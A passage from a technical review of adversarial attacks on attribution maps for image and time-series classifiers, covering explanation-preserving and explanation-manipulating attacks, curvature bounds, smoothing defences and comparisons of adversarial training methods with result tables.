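The last row is typical of a fixed-budget attack that ends far past the decision boundary. Such an attack causes a much larger change than a minimum-norm attack would. An attacker who wants to preserve the maps should therefore stop as soon as the prediction flips, although the wrong prediction will then have lower confidence.

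### One class, two classes or all of them

Boopathy and colleagues tested the argument with an attack that flips the prediction while changing the maps as little as possible. It minimises a C&W-style margin penalty plus the map distance, and a search over the weight of the penalty finds the smallest distance at which the attack still succeeds. They ran it separately with the distance for the true class only, for the true and target classes, and for all classes. Their results for the ℓ1 distance, after dividing each difference by the range of the original map, were:

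| Dataset and explainer | One class | Two classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CAM | 3.07 | 3.27 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-10, CAM | 1.95 | 2.50 | 1.79 |
| Restricted ImageNet, CAM | 49.3 | 62.0 | 49.9 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 6.36 | 6.79 | 4.37 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.95 | 4.98 | 2.85 |

The two-class distance is the hardest to reduce in every row. The all-class distance is lower because the average includes classes that don't have to change. With ten classes and logits of 6 and 2 for the two that matter, the required change of 4 averages out to 0.4.

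The one-class and two-class distances differ less than the theory might suggest. An attacker who has to preserve only the true class's map could in principle leave it unchanged, as in the row with logits of 6 and 6, but in practice the map still changed a lot. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the two distances were almost equal. Raising the attacker's budget by 60% helped little, changing the one-class distance for CAM by 5 to 9% and the two-class distance by 1 to 3%.

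The budgets may explain this. They ranged from the smallest that let PGD succeed to only 1.6 times that, which left little room for repairing a map. ADV² had a budget of 8/255 against undefended networks, probably several times what it needed to flip the prediction. The experiment therefore shows that two-class maps are harder to preserve than one-class maps, but not that one-class maps are hard to preserve with a normal budget.

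In another test, the bound was fairly tight. The median two-class distance on MNIST was 9.82, compared with a median bound of 8.11. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 4.36 and 3.54. This supports the theory, but it also means that an attacker can keep the change in the explanation fairly close to the theoretical minimum.

Boopathy and colleagues also used the measure in training, penalising the largest such change in the maps. Their CIFAR-10 networks were 27 to 29% accurate under PGD attacks at 8/255, compared with 17% for networks given ordinary adversarial training.

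### How far the bound reaches

The bound limits how little the raw scores can change, but it says nothing about where the map points. Suppose an image has three regions and an attack moves the logits from 6 and 2 to 4 and 4:

| Map | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old class | (3.6, 1.8, 0.6) | (2.4, 1.2, 0.4) |
| New class | (1.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (2.4, 1.2, 0.4) |

Each map changes by an ℓ1 distance of 2, which equals the minimum average. But the regions contribute 60%, 30% and 10% in all four maps, and every rank correlation, cosine similarity and top-k overlap is 1. If software scales each heat map to its own highest value, the pictures before and after the attack are identical.

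Normalisation is safe only if it divides both maps of a class by the same number, as Boopathy and colleagues did in their experiments. Dividing each map by its own total or range removes the change that completeness forces. Without normalisation, the size of the bound is hard to interpret, because multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the bound ten times larger without changing any prediction.

A forced change can also be hard to see in a raw map whose positive and negative scores largely cancel out. An Integrated Gradients map with a total of 6 might have positive scores that sum to 33 and negative scores that sum to −27. Its absolute scores sum to 60, so a forced change of 2 is only about 3% of that. The ℓ2 distance gives even less protection, because a total change of 2 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels has an ℓ2 size of only 0.02.

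The bound doesn't apply to the two maps a user compares, which are the old class's map before the attack and the new class's map after it. If the logits go from 6 and 2 to 2 and 6, both maps sum to 6, so they could be identical without contradicting the theorem.

The theorem also requires complete maps, which rules out the plain gradient, GradCAM, MASK and RTS. Sarpong and Commey class the whole CAM family as incomplete, while Boopathy and colleagues treat CAM as complete. The raw CAM grid adds up to the logit, apart from any constant term in the final layer, but a clipped or rescaled map may not. ADV²'s success against CAM is compatible with the bound because Zhang and colleagues compared maps of the predicted class on a scale from 0 to 1.

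An experiment with Integrated Gradients suggests that these gaps matter in practice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, attacked classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings. Their attack, TSEF, selects a few short stretches of the series and alters the frequencies in them, while keeping the map close to a reference that marks the important time steps. They scored the match with the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on the order of the attribution scores and is 1 for a perfect match. On one synthetic dataset, the results for Integrated Gradients were:

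| Attack | Success | Match with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.3% | 0.191 |
| ADV², adapted to time series | 83.8% | 0.417 |
| TSEF | 85.2% | 0.545 |

Although Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, both attacks kept its map much closer to the reference than PGD did. They still did some damage: on a related precision score, TSEF reached 0.341 and PGD 0.097, while random noise, which almost never produced the target class, scored 0.468. With TIMEX++, an explainer designed for time series, TSEF's match to the reference was 0.845, higher than the 0.786 under random noise. Integrated Gradients was therefore more resistant than TIMEX++, but not enough for a user to rely on.

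### Which checks can the attack pass?

An explanation-preserving attack can pass both a visual check of the predicted class's map and a comparison with the original map by IoU or average distance. It is more likely to fail a check like ExAD's, which tests whether the map is normal for the new label. To pass that check, the attacker would have to switch to a dual attack and choose a map that suits the new label. Zhang and colleagues showed that this is feasible, at least for a single explainer. They forced the maps of attacked images to resemble that of a random image from another class, and all four versions of the attack still reached their target class every time on ResNet-50.

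Detectors that ignore explanations can still catch an attack that preserves the map. One such detector, feature squeezing, simplifies an image and checks whether the prediction changes. Using a slight blur, it caught 97.3% of PGD images and about 99% of ADV² images aimed at MASK or RTS. When Zhang and colleagues added the detector to the attack's loss, the rates fell to 16.5% for MASK and 3.4% for RTS, and the maps stayed about as close to the originals as before. The detector used only one kind of simplification at a time, and other kinds still caught up to about half of the adapted images.

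Only Boopathy and colleagues' check catches every successful attack. It uses a complete method, raw scores, and maps of both classes before and after the attack, with an alarm set below half the original margin. But it requires the original image, and anyone who has that image can run the classifier on it and see that the prediction has changed. The measure is useful for training and comparing models, but it can't protect a user who has only the altered image.

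## Why can an explanation change when the prediction does not?

A prediction depends on the model's scores, while a gradient map depends on how those scores respond to small changes in the input. In a deep network, that response can differ greatly between two nearly identical images with the same scores. Prediction-preserving attacks exploit this. Researchers disagree about whether the flaw lies in the explanation method or the model.

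### Three ways to disturb a map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned an attack much like PGD against the explanation. It takes 300 small steps within an ℓ∞ budget, but each step follows the gradient of a measure of change in the map instead of the gradient of the loss. Among the images it passes through that keep the original label, it returns the one whose map has changed most. They tried three objectives:

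- the top-k attack lowers the scores of the *k* pixels that ranked highest on the original image;
- the mass-centre attack moves the average position of the pixels, weighted by their scores, as far as possible;
- the targeted attack shifts the map towards a region that the attacker chooses.

In one targeted attack, the model still recognised a trailer truck, but the maps highlighted a cloud above it.

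The main test used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. The explanation methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the score back through the network according to how far each unit's activation differs from its value on a reference input. For all three methods, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after random noise moved every pixel by 8 levels out of 255. At the same limits on pixel change, the top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced both the overlap and the rank correlation far more than noise did. Even a limit of 2 levels allowed significant changes to the maps. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

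The low overlap under noise overstates how much change a person would notice. Ghorbani and colleagues found that noise changed which pixels ranked highest but hardly altered the map's overall shape. The mass-centre attack did alter the shape, and that change is better evidence of a misleading explanation than a fall in overlap.

Influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating how much each training image affected it, can also be attacked. In a test on a model that distinguished roses from sunflowers, a single-step attack similar to FGSM reduced the influence of the three most important training images. With a budget of 8 levels, only two of the top five training images stayed in the top five on average, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about 10 levels lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8, so the loss of correlation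 under attack came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

### Copying another image's explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder goal. Their attacker chooses a complete target map $m$ and minimises

$$\lVert E(x') - m \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of all the model's outputs and γ balances the two terms. The second term is stricter than a requirement to keep the label, because it also holds the model's confidence steady.

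As with ADV², a ReLU network's second derivatives give the search no useful signal, so Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with softplus during the search, then tested the finished image on the original network. Softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, is a rounded version of ReLU that becomes sharper as β grows.

"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" reports attacks on six explanation methods for VGG-16, a convolutional network, using 100 ImageNet photographs per method. Each attack altered a photograph so that its explanation map would resemble that of another photograph. In one example, the map for a dog came to resemble the map for a cat. The attack worked on all six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change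 in the output was about 0.001. The attack's formula doesn't limit how much an image can change, but the altered images remained very similar to the originals.

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, ran this kind of attack on VGG-16 and measured how much closer it brought each map to its target:

| Explanation | Rise in correlation with the target | Rise in overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
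|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The table shows that an attacker can steer all four individual methods. It does not establish a ranking, because the rises in correlation also depend on how similar two unrelated maps are to begin with, which varies between methods. Integrated Gradients had the largest rise, although Ghorbani and colleagues had found it the hardest to disturb.

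These attacks need many steps and full access to the model. *eXIAA* presents an attack on explanations that needs neither.

### How a score can stay the same while its gradient turns

For example, suppose a model with two inputs computes the score $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and predicts the positive class when the score is above 0.5. A ReLU network can compute this score as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$.

At (1.01, 1.00) the score is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map gives all the importance to the first input. At (1.00, 1.01) the score is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Moving each input by 0.01 has reversed the map, and a change of just over 0.005 per input would have been enough. Changing the prediction takes a change of 0.51, about 100 times as much, so this model could appear very robust in a PGD test of its predictions.

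The score has a crease where the two input values are equal, and its slope changes abruptly there even though its value is continuous. Integrated Gradients maps also change abruptly across the crease. With a baseline of (0, 0), the straight line to each input stays on that input's side, so the maps are (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.01). Both are complete, since the values in each add up to 1.01. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in a two-input network, where neighbouring points on opposite sides of a ridge can have very different paths to the baseline.

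For a smooth model, a small change δ to the input changes the gradient map by approximately $H\delta$. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which measure how each entry of the gradient responds to each input. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map cannot change.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a limit from this:

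$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert_2 \le H^* \cdot L .$$

$H^*$ is the largest norm the Hessian can have, and $L$ is the length of a path between the two inputs. The more sharply the score curves, the more its gradient can change over a short distance. The 2019 paper gives a version for paths along which the output stays constant. This version scales each gradient to length 1 and replaces $H^*$ with the greatest curvature of the surface of equal output. $L$ is then measured along that surface, and may be much longer than the straight line between the two images.

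Both results are upper limits on how much a map can change. High curvature allows a large change, but the actual change depends on the direction of the perturbation. In the two-input model, for example, raising both inputs equally never changes the map.

The curvature argument is still in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses the Hessian eigenvalue with the largest absolute value to limit the worst-case change in attribution. The paper also covers transformers that classify images.

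Ghorbani and colleagues add that a large number of pixels makes maps more fragile. Their simplest case is a model $g(w^\top x)$, which applies a curved function $g$ to one weighted sum. A step in FGSM's direction changes each attribution score by a fraction that grows with the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and so with the number of pixels. Because this fraction is the same for every pixel, the whole map becomes brighter or dimmer, and the normalised maps in their experiments would not change. For the ranking of features to change, the model has to combine at least two different weighted sums, as the two-input model does.

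In such models, the direction that most changes the map generally differs from the one that most changes the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that they could be close to perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, so the result suggests that the two weaknesses are largely separate. An attack aimed at the prediction may therefore fail to reveal that the explanation is fragile.

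### Smoothing the explanation

If sharp curvature makes maps unstable, one remedy is to explain a smoother version of the model. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing in 2019. It computes the map from a copy of the network in which softplus replaces ReLU, while the original network still makes the prediction. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, so a smaller β lowers the curvature.

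In the two-input model, the Hessian norm is at most β/2 and the two inputs are 0.014 apart in ℓ2. Multiplying these gives the limit in the last column:

| Function used for the map | Map at (1.01, 1.00) | Map at (1.00, 1.01) | ℓ2 distance | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | Infinite |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
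| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.07 | 0.07 |

SmoothGrad has a similar effect. If it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input, the first input is larger in about 53% of the noisy copies of (1.01, 1.00) and 47% of the copies of (1.00, 1.01). The average gradients are therefore (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53).

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a link between the two methods for a one-layer network. Wang and colleagues proved that, for any network, SmoothGrad's average is the plain gradient of a blurred model. The blurred model's score at each point is the original model's average score when noise is added to that point. They also showed that the SmoothGrad map changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs, where $F$ is the largest absolute score and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

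That guarantee is too loose to be useful for ordinary attacks on photographs. If the scores are probabilities and σ is 0.1, it limits the map's change to 200 per unit of ℓ2 distance. Changing every value in a typical ImageNet input by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12, so the limit is about 2,400. But gradients of a model blurred this much are never longer than about 8, so two of them can't differ by more than about 16.

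The case for smoothing therefore rests on experiments. When Dombrowski and colleagues lowered β on manipulated images, the maps became close to the originals again. They also attacked the smoothed methods, and both β-smoothing and SmoothGrad were substantially harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed versions. Smoothing also helped methods such as LRP, which the curvature theorem does not cover. β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy. Wang and colleagues tested two attacks at four budgets on three image datasets, and SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on most measures.

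Gan and colleagues use medians instead. They make explanation maps for many noisy copies of an image, estimate a range for each feature's median score and average the scores that fall within it. This reduces the influence of a few extreme maps. In one example, the method recovered a plausible LRP map for a picture of an abacus after an attack had made the map irrelevant.

Smoothing can bring two maps closer without keeping the same features at the top. With β at 10, the maps in the table are only 0.07 apart, but the most important input still switches. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, show the same mismatch on an image. One altered map shared only 36% of the original map's top 50 features, while another that was further from the original shared 92%. They prove that the stability of a ranking depends on the gap between the features' scores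 as well as on curvature. In the two-input model, smoothing lowers the curvature but also shrinks that gap from 1 to 0.05.

### Is the explainer or the model at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a gradient map correctly describes how the network responds to tiny changes at each input, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) likewise recommends changing how models are trained instead of designing new explainers. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues also shifted to remedies applied during training.

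Rieger and Hansen object to β-smoothing because it explains a different network from the one that made the prediction, which they say "defeats the purpose of the explanation". The same objection applies to SmoothGrad, given Wang and colleagues' result. Rieger and Hansen prefer to average the normalised maps from several methods, which does not change the network. In their test, the average was harder to manipulate than any single method, even when the attacker knew about the averaging. But the average combines scores that measure different things, so the meaning of a high score is less clear.

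The two-input model shows that each position is partly right. At (1.01, 1.00), the gradient (1, 0) is correct, since a tiny change to the second input has no effect on the score. Setting the first input to zero only lowers the score from 1.01 to 1.00, though a reader would probably conclude from the gradient that the prediction depends on that input alone. The map gives the correct gradient but is of little use to someone who wants to know what the prediction depends on.

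Shapley values are more stable here. With a baseline of (0, 0), they are (0.51, 0.50) at the first point and (0.50, 0.51) at the second, so the model's crease does not make every explanation unstable. The gradient and Integrated Gradients depend on which side of the crease the input is on, whereas the Shapley value also depends on the model's output when either input is absent.

Where the fault lies therefore depends on what the explanation is for, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued about stability. For debugging, the jump matters because it is a real property of the model, and smoothing would hide it. A smoothed map can help show what a prediction rests on, but only if the smoothed model behaves much like the original. Anyone using such a map should at least check that both models make the same prediction.

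### What a test can conclude

Random noise, LIME's own randomness and attacks that preserve the prediction can all change an explanation map, so a changed map does not show that anyone attacked the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2020 that adding small amounts of Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images made the maps less similar much faster than it lowered accuracy.

An unchanged prediction does not show that the map can be trusted. Realistic images fill only a thin surface, often called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that a function on such a surface can be extended to the surrounding space with any derivatives in the directions that lead off the surface. For example, suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in all real data. Three models with scores $x_1$, $x_2$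 and $100x_1 - 99x_2$ then can't be told apart by testing their predictions on real data, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99).

A test of explanations therefore needs its own attack, which tries to change the map while keeping the prediction fixed. The test should record the change in the model's scores as well as the label, since an attack can keep the label the same while the confidence drops sharply. The attack also has to target the explanation that users will see. If they see SmoothGrad maps, the attack should average gradients over noisy copies of the input, because an attack on the plain gradient may fail against SmoothGrad when a direct attack would succeed.

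## Does a model that resists attacks also give stable explanations?

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier's attribution maps harder to manipulate, even when the training doesn't use the maps. But it doesn't guarantee stable maps. Researchers have changed how a model's maps behave while its robust accuracy stayed about the same. Studies disagree partly because they score stability differently. For example, a map that never changes gets a perfect score on one common measure and the worst possible score on another.

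### Cleaner gradients

By 2019, researchers had noticed in several studies that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look cleaner to people than those of ordinary networks. This was the first sign of a link between robustness and explanations. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) suspected that the gradients look cleaner because adversarial training keeps the loss gradient close to the data manifold, so that following it leads towards other realistic images.

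To test this, they trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them under an ℓ2 budget. They then passed each adversarial example through a generative model that had learned to compress and rebuild real images, and used the distance between the example and its rebuilt version to estimate how far the example was from the manifold. On all three datasets, adversarial examples were closer to the manifold for adversarially trained networks than for normally trained ones, and training with a larger budget brought them even closer.

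Their proposed explanation is that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts towards features that hardly vary in the data. Suppose one class lies around (1, 0.01) and the other around (−1, −0.01). A linear model with weights (1, 100) separates them, but its gradient points almost entirely along the second input, where the classes barely differ, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.02 flips its prediction. A model with weights (1, 0) also separates the classes, but its gradient points along the first input, and flipping its prediction takes a change of 1. Adversarial training favours the second model. In a two-dimensional test, Kim and colleagues found that stronger attacks during training removed more of the tilt, but the explanation is still a conjecture for real images.

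A clean map may still misrepresent the model. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces sharp maps partly by recovering the image. Kim and colleagues therefore removed the pixels that each map ranked highest, retrained a network on the damaged images and compared its loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random pixels. The stronger the attack used in adversarial training, the better the maps did on this test. A second test, which removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead, gave mostly the same result, except for the plain gradient of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks.

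None of these results is about stability. Both linear models above have constant gradients, so no attack can change either model's map, even though only one of the maps is clean.

### Robust attribution regularization

Robust attribution regularization (RAR), which Jiefeng Chen and four co-authors introduced in 2019, trains a network for stable explanations directly. For an input $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, it minimises

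$$-\log p_y(x') + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x, x') \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the usual loss in adversarial training. In the second, $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ is an Integrated Gradients map that divides the change in the loss among the pixels, using the original image as the baseline. Its entries add up to the change in the loss, but the ℓ1 norm sums their absolute values, so positive and negative entries don't cancel. If one pixel raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 2, the loss rises by 1, but the penalty is 5.

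RAR's objective differs from that of ordinary adversarial training only to the extent that the loss is nonlinear within the budget. If the loss were exactly linear there, FGSM would move every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so no entries would cancel. The penalty would then equal the rise in the loss, which ordinary adversarial training is already designed to keep small.

Hahnemann and colleagues apply RAR to other explanation methods by replacing the second term with a distance between the maps of $x$ and $x'$. This version has a loophole, because a model that gave the same map for every image would reduce the distance to zero.

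### Ten models under six attacks

Hahnemann and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared nine defences with an undefended model. They used GradCAM on ResNet20, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They trained three original networks and averaged the results. The defences were:

- PGD training, TRADES and MART, which are ordinary forms of adversarial training. PGD training is the method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES trains on the original images and penalises differences between the model's probabilities before and after an attack. MART gives more weight to images that the model tends to misclassify.
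- X-PGD, X-TRADES and X-MART, which extend these methods with penalties for changes in the map, including changes from the original network's maps.
- RAR, adapted to GradCAM.
- ATEX and CRC, two existing defences that aim for stable maps but don't train on worst-case attacks. ATEX uses changes at right angles to the gradient, and CRC uses uniform noise.

The six attacks consisted of one prediction-only attack, one explanation-preserving attack, two prediction-preserving attacks and two dual attacks. In each pair, one attack was designed to turn the map into a bright square, and the other to make it as different as possible from the original.

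Every attack except the prediction-only one ran PGD on a joint loss like that of ADV². For goals that required a wrong prediction, raising the loss of the correct class worked poorly because the prediction term kept growing and outweighed the map term. The explanation-preserving attack left accuracy at 62.8% this way. Targeting the highest-scoring wrong class instead reduced accuracy to 0% and changed the GradCAM map by a mean squared error of only 0.001.

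Hahnemann and colleagues measured five things about the maps:

- forgeability, the distance between the attacked map and the attacker's target;
- the fooling rate, which is the share of attacked maps that come close enough to the target, using a threshold based on the judgements of seven people;
- vulnerability, the distance between the same model's maps before and after the attack;
- fidelity, the distance between the original model's map and the defended model's map of the same clean image;
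- deviation, the distance between the original model's clean map and the defended model's attacked map.

Despite its name, a lower fidelity score means that the defence changed the maps less.

### Why attacks on maps need more steps

The attacks had to run much longer than an ordinary attack on a prediction. In a preliminary test of the dual attack, robust accuracy levelled off early, but the distance to the target map took at least 200 steps to settle. Hahnemann and colleagues therefore used 200 steps for map attacks during training and 500 in the final tests. They also retuned each attack for every defended model.

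The difference is probably because a prediction flips as soon as one logit overtakes another, while an attack on the explanation has to bring the values at every position closer to a target map and also control the prediction. The tuned steps were also small, at about 0.001 each, so a pixel needs around 30 steps to reach the edge of the budget. A researcher who copied the 7 or 20 steps of a typical PGD test could therefore mistake an unfinished attack for a stable explanation.

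### What the prediction-only attack did

The results for the prediction-only attack were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Map change under attack | Clean map's distance from original model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 4.9% | 0.061 | 0 |
| PGD training | 76.1% | 45.5% | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 41.2% | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| MART | 74.6% | 49.1% | 0.035 | 0.047 |
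| X-PGD | 69.6% | 41.0% | 0.043 | 0.051 |
| X-TRADES | 78.3% | 32.8% | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| X-MART | 70.2% | 47.5% | 0.048 | 0.069 |
| RAR | 69.6% | 40.9% | 0.043 | 0.051 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 10.6% | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 9.9% | 0.116 | 0.108 |

Ordinary adversarial training cut the average map change by over 40%, but it also prevented most of the prediction changes, and the average includes images whose prediction stayed the same. The attack lowered accuracy by 87 points for the undefended model and by 31 for the PGD-trained model. If maps changed only when the attack caused an error, the average change per error would be 0.070 for the undefended model and 0.114 for the trained one. Maps surely change somewhat even without an error, so these are not real estimates. But they show that the lower average isn't evidence of a more stable map once the prediction has changed.

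The prediction-only attack was also too weak. The PGD-trained model's accuracy fell to 35.0% under the explanation-preserving attack, about 10 points lower than under the prediction-only attack. Requiring an attack to preserve the explanation map can't make the best possible attack stronger, so a stronger prediction-only attack must exist. The likely cause is too few steps, since Hahnemann and colleagues list only seven for this attack.

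### Where ordinary adversarial training did best

Attacks that leave the prediction alone give clearer evidence about the maps, and here the differences between defences were much larger:

| Defence | Fooling rate, square target | Map change, no target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0.329 |
| PGD training | 0.3% | 0.021 |
| TRADES | 0.3% | 0.023 |
| MART | 0.1% | 0.017 |
| X-PGD | 99.9% | 0.303 |
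| X-TRADES | 0.2% | 0.037 |
| X-MART | 69.2% | 0.098 |
| RAR | 98.3% | 0.294 |
| ATEX | 30.8% | 0.098 |
| CRC | 38.4% | 0.175 |

All three forms of ordinary adversarial training reduced the fooling rate to almost 0% without using explanation maps. RAR and X-PGD barely helped, even though they train models against these same attacks.

Another experiment by Hahnemann and colleagues suggests that the choice of training attack caused this failure. When they switched RAR and X-PGD to prediction-only attacks, the fooling rate for the square fell to 0.2% for both. Training on attacks that try to flip the prediction therefore seems to matter more than adding the map to the loss.

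X-TRADES is an exception to the general finding. The version trained against the square attack matched ordinary adversarial training's fooling rate, and its clean accuracy was at least 8 points higher, at 88.1%. It would be the better choice for someone worried only about this kind of attack, but its accuracy under the prediction-only attack was just 9.6%.

The "prediction-preserving" attacks did not strictly preserve predictions, because they pushed each image towards its correct label. The PGD-trained model's accuracy rose from 76.1% on clean images to 95.9% under attack, so the attack corrected the model's mistakes on about a fifth of the images. A stricter test would keep the model's original prediction fixed, whether or not it was correct.

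Dual attacks had a fooling rate of 99.8% against the undefended model and 0.1% or less after ordinary adversarial training. The attacker could still cause many wrong predictions in the trained model but could no longer choose the explanation map that came with them.

Stable maps can also help an attacker. The explanation-preserving attack lowered the PGD-trained model's accuracy by 41 points but changed the model's map by only 0.017. A user who relied on changes in the map to detect attacks would probably miss this one.

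### What the protection costs

Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 17 points. Hahnemann and colleagues put the loss at 5 to 22 points across all the defences. The ordinary methods trained much faster, taking 91 to 96 seconds for one pass through the data, compared with about 600 for RAR and the three extensions and 757 for ATEX.

Defenders also don't seem to have to guess the attacker's target map. Models trained against a map that highlights the left half of the image also resisted attacks that aimed for the right half, and vice versa. The fooling rate never exceeded 1%.

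Hahnemann and colleagues say it is still unclear why ordinary adversarial training works. One possibility is that GradCAM builds its map from the same late-layer features that determine the logits, so training that stabilizes those features stabilizes both the map and the logits. If so, the result may not hold for plain-gradient maps, which depend on how the logits respond to each pixel. The study covers only one explanation method and one small network, so it can't settle this.

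### Stable but uninformative

As with max-sensitivity, a constant map would get the best possible vulnerability score, zero. Hahnemann and colleagues added fidelity and deviation to catch this, because a constant map would usually be far from the original model's maps. They criticise earlier work on training for stable explanations because it left out such a comparison with the original model.

The fidelity scores of the ordinary methods, 0.036 to 0.047, are higher than their map changes under prediction-preserving attacks, so the training itself altered the maps more than those attacks did. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a robust model that has stopped using fragile features should produce different maps from the original model. In that case, a low fidelity score would be a bad sign. Although fidelity scores can be used to detect a constant map, they can't establish which of two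 different maps is right.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, raise a related objection, that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region. Their training method penalises both changes in the GradCAM map under attack and mismatches between the map and a mask of the relevant region. Hahnemann and colleagues avoid masks drawn by people because these could force a model to rely on human categories.

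### Evidence that the two can come apart

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, dispute the link between the two kinds of robustness. Their attack tries to make one image's explanation map resemble another's. They then measure the squared distance left between the two maps and count a larger distance as a more robust explanation. To limit the number of pairs, they sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters and took 15 from each, which gave 22,350 pairs.

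They first trained networks with TRADES and varied α, the weight on resisting attacks. The distances below are in units of 10⁻⁷, and the last column is calculated from them:

| α | Robust accuracy | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 | 36% |
| 1 | 28.3% | 17.3 | 10.9 | 37% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 38% |

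Robust accuracy and the final distance appear strongly correlated, but the more robust networks' maps of different images were also further apart before the attack. The attack reduced the starting distance by almost as large a share on the most robust network as on the undefended one. Chen and colleagues therefore do not attribute the higher final distances to better classification robustness.

Their next experiment looked at the loss landscape, meaning how a loss changes as the input moves. For the classification loss, adversarially trained networks have a flatter landscape, so an attacker gains less from a small step. Chen and colleagues plotted the equivalent curve for the explanation,

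$$\ell(\gamma) = \lVert E(x + \gamma d) - E(t) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $E$ is the attribution map, $t$ is the image whose map the attacker wants to copy, $d$ is random Gaussian noise and γ is its strength. If robust explanations worked like robust predictions, the curve should be flatter for networks with higher scores. The curves sat at different heights, but their flatness was about the same.

They then tried to change the landscape directly. Their method, SEP, adds the term $\lambda \lVert E(x+\zeta) - E(x) \rVert_2^2$ to ordinary adversarial training, where ζ is Gaussian noise. A positive λ flattens the landscape and a negative one sharpens it. With gradient times input as the explanation method and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

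| Training | Robust accuracy | Distance before attack | Distance after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 |
| With flattening | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| With sharpening | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 |

Robust accuracy hardly changed, while the final distance varied sixfold. Flattening the landscape made the explanation less robust by this score. The paper concludes that flattening improves explanation robustness, but its tables consistently show a decline.

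### Reconciling the results

The way the score is defined can explain much of the conflict. It measures the distance between the attacked map and the attacker's target, which is another image's map, while vulnerability measures how far a map moves from its original state. If a model gave the same map for every image, the attacked map would already match the target. The distance between them would be zero, the worst possible score, but vulnerability would also be zero, the best possible value. SEP's flattening term also rewards constant maps, so it may have made different images' maps more alike.

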